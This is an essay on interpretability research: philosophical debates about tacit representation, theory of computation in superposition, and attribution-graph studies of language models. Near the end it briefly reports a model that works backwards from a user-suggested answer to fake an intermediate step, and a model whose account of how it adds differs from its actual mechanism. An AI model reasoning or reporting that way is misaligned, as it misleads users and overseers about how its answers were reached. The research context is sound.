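Philosophers disagree about whether a tacit representation is a representation at all. Spitzer argues that it is, because the circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and their function is to do it. Cummins (1986) argues in *Inexplicit Information* that a system that merely executes a rule represents it no more than a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, stretch". The disagreement matters little for dictionaries, because on both views the activations needn't contain an item for the rule.

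Cummins's main example comes from Dennett, who heard a programmer complain that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Dennett reports that nothing in the program meant anything like that. Cummins works out several ways this could happen.

The program might have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece, which early in the game is usually the queen. The program would then represent the goal "bring out the queen", but only while running. Cummins sets this case aside as boring, but it matters for interpretability because someone who read only the code could miss a goal that would be visible in the program's memory during a game.

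Alternatively, the early queen moves could result from the order in which the program considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the least valuable and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, which is harder to achieve in an opening, the program will get to the queen too soon. Cummins also describes a program for finding electrical faults that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even though it hasn't stored this in memory.

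The opponent can also be part of the explanation. Perhaps good players respond to the program's tactics in a way that leaves only the queen able to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy", which lead to a house without specifying where it is, and work only because the streets and cars are where they are.

Language models could have counterparts to the last two cases. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so a part in layer 20 can rely on work done in layer 10 without any feature recording that that work is finished. And when a model writes out its reasoning, its own text becomes part of its surroundings. It might backtrack because the text contains a contradiction and it predicts what usually follows one. Part of the process would then be in the text, and a dictionary of activations would not show that part as a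 backtracking feature.

In the remaining case, the program contains an instruction to bring out the queen early and executes it. Cummins argues that such a program doesn't believe it should bring out the queen, because it can't reason from the rule or revise it. By contrast, a rule that is merely held in memory isn't executed unless the program also passes control to it, which is Carroll's lesson applied to programs.

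### Smith's objections to the strong feature hypothesis

Smith applies Dennett's distinction to sparse dictionaries, again using chess. A network that chooses legal moves very probably represents the board, but that doesn't explain how it chooses a move from the represented board. At some point it has to stop representing and act. It might look up an explicit rule about how knights move, or it might have a collection of circuits and heuristics that together produce legal knight moves, with no part that represents the rule. In the second case, the circuits are primary, and they sometimes produce features as a by-product.

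A language model can also generate an explanation of how knights move, so it must contain something that lets it do so, but this need not be what produces its moves. Ryle likewise observes that people can give good advice without knowing how to behave. A feature active on explanations of the knight's move would count as a topic feature until someone showed that the model's play depends on it.

Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep came out better for A. The choice must be explicit somewhere, but Smith suggests the reasons may not be represented in anything smaller than the whole system.

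This example shows less than it may seem to, because AlphaZero's search keeps running totals for the moves it explores, and a researcher could read off from them that A scored higher than B. But no single entry contains the reason A scored higher, which depends on a great many positions and on how the search combined them. AlphaZero is therefore quite like the calculator, with explicit intermediate results and a process spread across all of them. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and uses AlphaZero only to show that this kind of tacit computation exists.

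Smith argues against the third premise with the example of a loop counter, which counts a model's own internal repetitions. The counter could be explicit, lie along one direction and have a simple job, yet nobody could understand it without knowing the procedure. A feature for "nth item in a list" is easier to recognise, but Smith points out that it counts something in the input.

Smith saw a milder version of the problem in Pythia, a family of small language models. In one grammatical circuit, some SAE features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these features appeared to have a narrower role on the inputs that activated them most. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it and may vary from one circuit to another.

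Smith also asks how much it explains to say that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". This partly describes how the network stores the result, but doesn't explain how the network reaches it. A feature that only detects letters of the Arabic alphabet is very different from one that is sensitive to grammar, and researchers have to study what feeds into the feature to tell which it is. A "planning feature" would leave much more unexplained, since most of what people want to know about planning is how the model does it.

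In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have had a firmer title, "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". Smith now thinks the regress was probably always enough to refute any version of the hypothesis in which each feature has a single understandable meaning. The regress is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we then have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

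Smith finds a weaker "atomic" version more defensible, in which a network represents the information it computes with mainly as directions, but those directions needn't mean anything to a person. Smith is still sceptical of this version. One reason for scepticism is evidence that some models represent numbers as positions on a helix, so that no single direction stands for a number.

### Explicit data and built-in rules

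Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who revived the idea that people think in an inner language, agreed with much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes his 1987 slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, a person must explicitly represent a belief if it helps cause what they think or do. Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but they don't need to represent that belief until the question comes up, because it has no effect before then.

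Fodor thought that the rules by which a mind manipulates its representations, unlike the representations themselves, can be built in. A rule has to be explicit only if consulting it is one of the causes of what the mind does. Dennett's chess program represents the board, but it gets its queen out early without consulting a rule about doing so, so Fodor wouldn't expect to find one represented there.

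Fodor (1968) had faced the regress much earlier, in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, where he imagines a little man who ties a person's shoes by following instructions. The instructions are the explanation, and the little man stands in for mechanisms psychologists can't yet describe. Fodor also noticed that some instructions can't be separate from others. If the little man needed one pamphlet for speaking Latin and another for speaking Latin well, he would need a third for following the second one well, and so on.

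In a network, the activations most obviously correspond to the data and the weights to the built-in rules. Fodor's position then predicts explicit representations of things like "B is 7" if a later step uses them. It predicts an explicit representation of an operation only if the network selects the operation by reading something that specifies it. Some directions, known as function vectors, seem to have this role.

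This division also protects one version of the strong feature hypothesis from the regress. Smith describes the ideal picture as a set of meaningful features "interacting with one another". If the interactions are part of the description, nothing has to understand the features, because the weights turn some features into others, just as they turn a and b into Z. The loop counter and the helix are then more serious problems than the regress. But this version no longer gives a reason to expect a feature for each process, because it describes processes by the connections between features.

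### What the regress proves

Suppose a system always consults a representation of how to perform an operation before performing it. Consulting is also an operation, so the system must first consult a representation of how to consult, and so on without end. A network with fifty layers finishes its run, so it must perform at least one operation without consulting such a representation.

This conclusion is very weak for a transformer. A transformer's multiplications, additions and ReLUs run without using any represented instructions, which is enough to stop the regress. The argument doesn't show that any larger process is tacit, let alone which ones are.

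A network could work as an interpreter, a program that reads other programs and carries them out. Its activations would hold a list of instructions, and its weights would perform only a few basic operations, such as reading the next instruction. It could have explicit instructions for planning, though probably many rather than one. The calculator is at the other extreme. Cummins notes that the same chess program can exist either as a file that an interpreter reads or as hardwired circuits, in which case nothing represents it. A language model might be close to the interpreter when it follows a procedure written in its prompt, and closer to the calculator when it adds two digits in a single pass.

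The regress also doesn't prove that a tacit process leaves no explicit sign of itself. Engineers could give the calculator a light that is on exactly when it adds, and removing the light would not change the sums. A feature that is active whenever a model plans could be like the light, or it could be more like the input c, which determines whether the network applies the rule.

The swap test for operation codes can help tell these apart. If the rule is built into the weights, there may be no single swap that works on every input. The researcher might have to edit the weights or change the activations differently for each input.

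Showing that a rule is tacit is harder than showing that it is explicit, because failing to find a direction that represents the rule proves little. Tracing how the network's parts produce the behaviour from start to finish, and finding that none of them represents the rule, would be more convincing.

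## What superposition theory says about computing, as opposed to storing

Researchers can rarely trace a computation from start to finish in a language model, but they can in the small networks that theorists use to study superposition. Much of the theorists' recent work is about how a network could compute with overlapping features instead of only storing them. They have found that a network can spread even a simple operation, such as checking whether two features are both present, over many neurons that also take part in other operations. However, the result still lies along one direction.

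### Why storing is cheaper

A layer that only records which properties a text has needs to keep interference between them small. If at most k properties are present at once, and each adds less than ε/k to the reading of any other, the total error stays below ε. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use this argument in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to show that, for a given error, a width of about k² log n is enough to store n properties. With k fixed, adding a fixed number of neurons therefore doubles the number of properties the layer can store. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better if later neurons read each property with a weighted sum.

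Computing a new property is a different problem from storing one. Suppose the layer has to work out whether a and b are both present. A weighted sum can't do this, because if it gives 0 when neither is present and 0 when either is present alone, it must also give 0 when both are. The network needs a nonlinear step, and an MLP layer has only one per neuron.

A network can also store properties well enough for a probe to read them, but not well enough to compute with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives examples where a probe can detect each of two stored properties without error, but the gap between "present" and "absent" is arbitrarily small. In such cases, there may be no MLP layer that would let a probe on its output detect when both properties are present.

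### Counting the tasks

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out how much more of a network's resources computing takes than storing. Their inputs are Boolean, so each property is either present or absent, and two are present at a time. A task is an ordered list of pairs, and for each pair the network must output whether both members are present. A single architecture must be able to perform every such task, given suitable weights for each.

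The proof relies on counting the possible tasks. For example, four inputs form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered lists of three pairs. The weights have to specify which list the network works on, which takes at least seven bits because six can distinguish only 64 lists. For lists of n pairs, the number of bits grows as n log n. A layer of m neurons that each read m numbers has m² weights, so if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, n can't exceed about m²/log m. By contrast, a layer of width m can store up to 2^O(m) features, where O(m) is some constant times m.

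If we ignore constants, a layer of 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 of these outputs. Doubling the number of outputs would take roughly 40% more neurons. A layer can store more outputs than it can compute because an activation only has to record which outputs are on, whereas the weights also have to specify how each output depends on the inputs.

The limit holds even if the network makes mistakes, as long as it is right on more than half of the inputs used in the proof, each of which contains exactly the two members of a listed pair. Extra layers or more precise weights would raise the limit. The limit also assumes that the order of the outputs matters. If only the set of pairs counts, the limit is weaker, and it disappears for the task of computing every possible pair, because there is only one such set.

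The bound also applies to the family of tasks as a whole, and Shi and colleagues point out that a single specialized function can need far fewer neurons. Computing all the pairs at once is one such function. Hänni and colleagues found a way to do it with a width that grows only as the square root of the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the number of pairs grows as the square. A trained language model is also a single function, so the bound doesn't determine how many features it computes. But the bound does suggest that a network can represent far more features as directions than it can compute, and that training therefore favors sharing neurons between operations.

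### Twenty-one operations in seven neurons

The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of inputs is to give each pair its own neuron, such as ReLU(a + b − 1). In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron is used for many pairs. It reads a random subset of the inputs, each with a weight of 1, and has an offset of −1, so it is active only when at least two of those inputs are present. The output for "a and b" is the average of all the neurons that read both.

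A version with seven inputs, a to g, is small enough to work through by hand. I have chosen the subsets instead of drawing them at random, because so small a network needs some luck:

| Neuron | Inputs it reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, e, f, g |
| 2 | b, c, f, g |
| 3 | b, c, d, e |
| 4 | a, c, e, g |
| 5 | a, c, d, f |
| 6 | a, b, e, f |
| 7 | a, b, d, g |

Every pair of inputs has exactly two neurons in common, and no two pairs share the same two. If a and b are present, neurons 6 and 7 each compute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every other neuron receives at most one of the two inputs and stays at 0. The reading for "a and b" is the average of neurons 6 and 7, which is 1. The reading for "a and e" is the average of neurons 4 and 6, which is 0.5, and the reading for "d and e" is the average of neurons 1 and 3, which is 0. None of the other pairs has a reading above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 gives the right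 answer for all 21 pairs. As long as no more than two inputs are present, seven neurons are enough to compute all 21 pairs, without a separate neuron for each.

Each neuron here reads four inputs and so takes part in six operations, which means none is dedicated to "a and b". Silencing neuron 6 lowers the reading for "a and b" from 1 to 0.5, which is below the threshold, and damages five other operations in the same way. But the result of "a and b" still has its own direction, with equal weights on neurons 6 and 7 and zero on the other five, and a later neuron can read it in one step.

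The small network fails when a third input is present. With a, b and c present, neurons 2 to 7 are all at 1, so the output for "a and d" is 1 although d is absent. The full construction makes this error small by using many more neurons. Any two inputs then share many neurons, and only a small fraction of those also read a given third input, so its effect on the average is small. The number of neurons needed for each operation grows slowly with the number of inputs, so operations are more spread out in larger networks.

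This proof is about very large networks, and its numbers are not useful estimates for real networks. The required width includes the eighth power of a logarithm, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

### What a dictionary would find in this layer

A researcher could train one SAE on the inputs to the seven-neuron layer and another on the neurons' values. The first could find features for a to g. The second could find a feature for each of the 21 pairs, since each pair has its own direction. When a and b are present, the researcher would see the features "a" and "b" before the step and the feature "a and b" after it.

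That is a correct list of the step's inputs and output. The step itself consists of the connections from a and b to neurons 6 and 7, the offsets and the ReLUs, and neither dictionary contains any of these. A bigger dictionary wouldn't help, because the dictionaries already describe the activations completely.

A transcoder comes closer. It could replace the layer with 21 units, one per pair of inputs, each of which adds 1 to the two neurons for that pair. This copy is exact when at most two inputs are present. But it has a separate unit for every operation, which the network does not. Their outputs differ when a, b and e are all present. Neuron 6 receives all three, so its value in the network is 3 − 1 = 2. In the transcoder, the units for "a and b", "a and e" and "b and e" each add 1 to neuron 6, for a total of 3. So even a transcoder feature that describes an operation accurately on ordinary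 inputs may not correspond to any single part of the model.

The pairing of inputs is visible in the weights, however. In the construction that Adler and Shavit use for most inputs, each output has its own set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to that set. Paired inputs therefore have similar weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for this pattern in small networks trained on Boolean formulas. They could recover the formula by matching each input with the one whose first-layer weights correlated most closely with its own. They knew what kind of formula to look for, which researchers studying a language model don't. Parameter decomposition, which splits up weights instead of activations, is an attempt to do without that knowledge.

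### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them, but an early experiment by Elhage and colleagues suggested that training sometimes finds something similar. They trained small networks to output the absolute value of each input. This normally takes two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When there were too few neurons for this and the inputs were usually zero, the networks shared neurons between inputs. In one arrangement, a neuron also excited an unrelated output, and a second neuron inhibited that output strongly enough to push it below zero, so that a final ReLU set it to zero.

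A larger experiment turned out to be misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. A network that computed ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of about 0.083 per active input. Their network had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

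Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network had a residual connection that carried the inputs in slightly overlapping directions, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. Correcting these leaks became part of the task. The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the leaks, and a network already trained with leaks lost its advantage as soon as training continued without them.

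Heimersheim, who worked on that result, then helped find a version of the network that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose one network gets one of two outputs right and the other wrong by 1, while a second network gets both wrong by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first network and 1.28 for the second, so squared error favours neglecting one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours spreading the error over both.

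With the new loss, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and ignoring half of them would have made the loss 28 times higher. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. To check that an input was identified by its set of neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the values that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second input's. Sharing neurons did make all the outputs somewhat too small.

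With squared error, the same 50 neurons learned half of the functions and ignored the other half. The way training weighs errors can therefore affect whether a network computes in superposition. Language models are trained with neither loss, and these experiments can't show which solution next-token prediction tends to produce.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same contrast in wider networks. After training with squared error, a weighted sum and a threshold could not identify at least one feature once two features were active. After training with the fourth power of the error, the same method could identify every feature in networks with 400 neurons, with up to ten active at once. But it also worked for random directions with up to eight active, so much of what a probe can read in such a network would be there without training. The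 relative advantage of training shrank as the networks grew wider.

### Circuits that use every neuron

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task. Most had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs. Three inputs were present at a time. Training produced a dense circuit rather than the sparse one Hänni and colleagues had designed. Every neuron read every input, using one of two weights (typically 0.1 and −0.25) in no obvious pattern, and contributed to every output. This was true even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own.

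The principle is easier to see with weights of 1 and −1 and no offset. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. If no other inputs are present, their values are:

| Present | Both weights 1 | 1 for a, −1 for b | −1 for a, 1 for b | Both weights −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
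| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of "a and b" is the sum of the first and last groups minus the two middle groups, all divided by 2. It is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Other inputs add noise to each neuron, but most of it averages out over the many neurons in a group. Each pair of inputs divides the same neurons into groups differently, so every neuron in the layer takes part in all 4,950 operations.

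Adding only the two middle groups gives "exactly one of a and b" instead. So "and" isn't built into any particular place in the layer. Whether these neurons compute "and" or "exactly one" depends on how a later part of the network reads them, and different parts could read them differently at the same time.

If language models contain circuits like this, it will be hard to find an operation by looking for a small set of connections that carries it out. Training spreads the work so widely partly because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in real training runs. But the task gave every pair of inputs equal importance, while few pairs of properties in real text are worth combining. A language model might spread the work less widely when it computes the few that matter.

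### Readable results that nothing uses

The table above doesn't depend on training, since a network with random weights also has neurons in all four groups. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pair readable with a small error, as long as few inputs are present at once. In Newgas's experiments, networks whose first layer stayed at its random starting values learned to read the pairs in a similar way, with a somewhat higher loss.

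This weakens a common kind of evidence about reasoning. Finding a direction that indicates when a text contains both premises of an argument doesn't establish that the model has combined them, because that direction could exist in a model that has learned nothing, and later layers may not use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why probes can detect when exactly one of two properties is present in language models, even for arbitrary pairs that there is no evident reason to compare. They recommend similar caution about features from sparse autoencoders.

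A useful control for such findings is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe does as well there, its success isn't evidence that the model learned to combine the premises. Even if the probe does better on the trained model, that doesn't show that the model uses the result. In the seven-neuron example, the next layer might use only "a and b", even though a probe could read the other twenty results just as easily.

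### Indirect evidence from language models

If a network computes in superposition over many layers, small errors from each step can add up. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that remove this interference before the next step. If large models compute in a similar way, some of their layers should suppress small disturbances in most directions while preserving the signal along the directions of real features, which researchers can test.

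In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed an early activation in a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. Small pushes had little effect. They then compared pushes along one direction with pushes split between two. For directions derived from contrasting sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", a split push had to be larger to have the same effect, so the effect depended on more than the size of the push. The difference was smaller for directions from an SAE, which they tested in one model, and almost absent for random directions.

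One would expect these results if the models correct errors feature by feature. However, a network that only stored features in superposition would also benefit from removing interference, so the results don't show that the models compute in superposition. Most of the theory assumes that features are either present or absent, and rarely present together. Real features may come in degrees, and many could be active at once. The theory's toy networks also have no attention.

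Hänni and colleagues design networks that carry out long sequences of Boolean operations by alternating computing layers with error-correcting ones. Each step performs more operations than a layer has neurons and leaves its results along readable directions, which the next step uses as inputs. Dictionaries trained on successive layers of such a network could recover every intermediate result, but there need not be a feature for the process as a whole.

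## Intermediate results: what circuit studies find when a model takes several steps

Researchers can look for intermediate results in a real language model by tracing how its features affect one another while it answers a prompt. They draw these effects as an attribution graph. Most of the graph's nodes are active features, and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another or to the answer.

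### How researchers build an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a model's MLPs, then run the model with the transcoder in their place. Each transcoder feature reads the activation at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can help reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The resulting model is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer model, its top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded the easiest predictions.

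To study a single prompt, researchers correct the transcoder's errors at every layer and token position in the copy of the model. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, at their values from the original model on that prompt. The copy then produces exactly the same output as the original, although it may compute that output differently.

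Freezing attention also makes the arithmetic simple. The effect of one feature on another is now its strength f multiplied by a weight w that stays the same for the whole prompt, and a feature's total input is a sum:

input = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A feature is active if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model write "Austin". A feature for naming a capital city has strength 2 and a weight of 0.4 to the same "Austin" feature. They contribute 1.5 and 0.8, for a total of 2.3. If the threshold is 2, the "Austin" feature activates, although neither contribution would have been enough alone. A graph of this example shows three features and two arrows, and the step that combines "Texas" with "capital" consists of the weights and the threshold.

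The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which contribute to features and to the answer, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. So Ameisen and colleagues calculate a replacement score, the share of the influence on the answer that traces back through features to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. A representative graph from a dictionary of 10 million features scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 when they used a separate ordinary transcoder for each layer.

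Researchers are likely to trace longer processes less completely, because errors enter at every step. If features and words supplied 80% of the input at each step, researchers could trace 64% of the influence through two steps and 51% through three.

Another limitation of freezing attention is that the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved there. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the completion to the earlier "Sally" but omits the step in which the model finds the earlier "Aunt" and takes the word after it.

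Something similar happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues needed a separate investigation to find three features that are active on the correct option and affect the choice. Backtracking could be hard to see for the same reason, since returning to an earlier point in a text may depend on where the model attends.

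### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, so these cases show that a mechanism can occur but not how often.

For one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could have memorised this answer, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

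In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, with some help from features for the word "state". Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly through features that promote that word. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step path.

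"Texas" is a group of several features here. Each is active in somewhat different contexts, and one responds to law and government in the state. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them by hand because they had a similar effect on this prompt. So even a simple intermediate result can be represented by several dictionary features.

To test whether the model uses this result, Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to minus twice their original strength and added features for another place, taken from similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Oakland. The prompt still asked about Dallas.

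| Features added in place of Texas | Multiple of their original strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople (93%) |

One would expect this pattern from an intermediate-result feature. If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas, the swap should not make it answer "Sacramento". The last three swaps are weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because features rarely reach eight times their usual strength. Reversing the Texas features may also have helped override the shortcut, so the swaps don't show how much the shortcut normally contributes.

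The fact that Dallas is in Texas is in the connections through which the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and has no node of its own. The two-step inference consists of one set of features activating another, which then combines with a third to produce the answer, and the published diagram has no separate group for "two-step inference".

In a medical example with more branches, Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication not named in the prompt. These activated features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct problems were also active, so the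 model represented more than one possible diagnosis before it answered.

### A hundred capitals, and some failures

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt as an introductory example, so it may not be typical. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested 100 similar prompts on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Half involved a US state and half a country. Grouping features by hand can take one or two hours per graph, so they had another language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature and then group the descriptions.

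This procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of the 100 prompts. On two of the other three, the features were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and on the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their strength raised it, so the model was using them, at least to some extent.

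The model represented the right state or country even on prompts where it failed to name the capital. A two-step inference can evidently fail because the second step goes wrong or because the correct path is too weak to outweigh another answer.

The model may also fail to apply the second step to a result it has just computed. In one set of experiments, researchers trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which ruled out memorised answers. Without writing out their steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. One possible reason is the fixed order of a transformer's layers. If the model retrieves the second fact in layer 10 but doesn't finish the first step until layer 15, the result comes too late to use. A written chain of thought avoids this problem because the written result is available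 from the first layer of the next forward pass.

The success on 97 prompts is weaker evidence about whether the model also has features for the operation, such as finding the state that contains a city. Patel and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to discard groups for sentence structure and for relations such as containment. If the graph had included a feature for "is located in", the procedure would probably have discarded it.

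Patel and colleagues also repeated the procedure with the model's own MLP neurons. GPT-5 mini placed 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. The intermediate state was sometimes missing, as with Vermont in a prompt about Burlington. The researchers suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clear concept. However, they kept about 150 neurons per graph and only about 45 transcoder features, so the neuron graphs probably included more nodes of minor importance. They also don't give an overall success rate for neurons to compare with the 97.

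On addition, the procedure did badly. It produced 1,885 groups from about 200 problems, but only 12 were labeled with anything like a step in the calculation. Most were labeled with a digit or the plus sign. The groups still did well on a standard test of interpretability, which shows that a set of clear labels can miss the calculation. In that test, a language model was given a group's description and ten features, one of which belonged to the group, and it picked the right one 87% of the time.

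### A rhyme chosen in advance

Planning seems more likely than geography to have its own feature. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model therefore didn't write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. The "rabbit" and "habit" features then affected the last word and also some earlier ones, including the "like" that introduces the comparison.

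When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features after "His hunger was", the line ended "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidate rhymes at the line break and added features for "green" from another poem, the model rewrote the line to end in "green" 73% of the time. Across 25 other poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. In the original couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break.

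Lindsey and colleagues report that the features for planned words seem to be ordinary word features. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts. A researcher who saw it in a list of active features could not tell that it was part of a plan. It is part of a plan because it is active before the line begins and affects the words leading up to the rhyme.

A separate feature could still start the planning. The graph includes features that are active near the end of a rhyming line, and these might signal to the rest of the network that a rhyme is due. But a general "planning" feature isn't needed to explain how the model uses a planned word in these experiments. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may sometimes write without a plan, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

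The same study describes a model working backwards in a written calculation. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes chose an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. A feature for that value might look the same as in an honest calculation, but the connections would differ, running from the suggested answer to the intermediate step.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59, although a single "adding" feature might seem more plausible here because addition has simple rules and a definite answer. One path estimates that the sum is around 92. The other uses only the last digits and finds that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

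Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the features. When they reversed the signal that the first number ends in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the wrong last one. This fits the idea that separate paths determine the size and the last digit. They warn against reading too much into the exact number. If the 8 came from the model adding 9 to itself, then by the same reasoning reversing the signal for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

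A lookup feature carries out the important step on the second path. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes sums that end in 5. Other lookup features handle other pairs, such as 7 and 8. In effect, the model has memorised a table for adding single digits, and each lookup feature corresponds to one entry.

The network needs something like this because a single unit can't detect a sum directly, for the same reason it can't detect when exactly one of two properties is present. A unit that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which use the same four numbers. A layer of lookup features solves the problem because a later feature can respond to any entry that gives the right sum.

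The lookup features are among the best evidence for units that carry out an operation, although each covers only a small part of addition. They are surprisingly general. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of academic journals. One citation was to volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal that started in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's most likely prediction for the year became 1998.

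The citation contains no instruction to add, so some other part of the model must determine that it should add and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how this happens.

Researchers found features that seem to have a controlling role in a longer calculation, (4 + 5) × 3. These features are active on expressions in which a sum will be multiplied by something. They help activate the lookup features for 4 + 5 and 3 × 9, and a feature that represents 9 as an intermediate result rather than the answer. They resemble an operation code, but for one kind of expression, and the lookup features still do the arithmetic.

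When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method, which schools teach. The features involved in explaining addition may therefore not reveal how the model adds.

### Predicting mistakes from the graph

If a process consists mainly of connections, its mistakes might be visible in the graph as a whole. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and made an attribution graph for each step of its written reasoning. They then trained a classifier to predict whether each step was correct, using statistics about its graph such as the number of active features, their strengths, their distribution across layers and how densely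 they were connected.

The table gives the classifier's results on arithmetic, Boolean logic and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Each figure is the chance that the method rates a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would give 50%. The second column shows the best result among methods that use only the model's output probabilities or its activations.

| Tested on | Best other method | Classifier trained on arithmetic | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on word problems |
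|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| Boolean logic | 58.8% | 61.6% | 75.9% | 45.8% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 70.2% |

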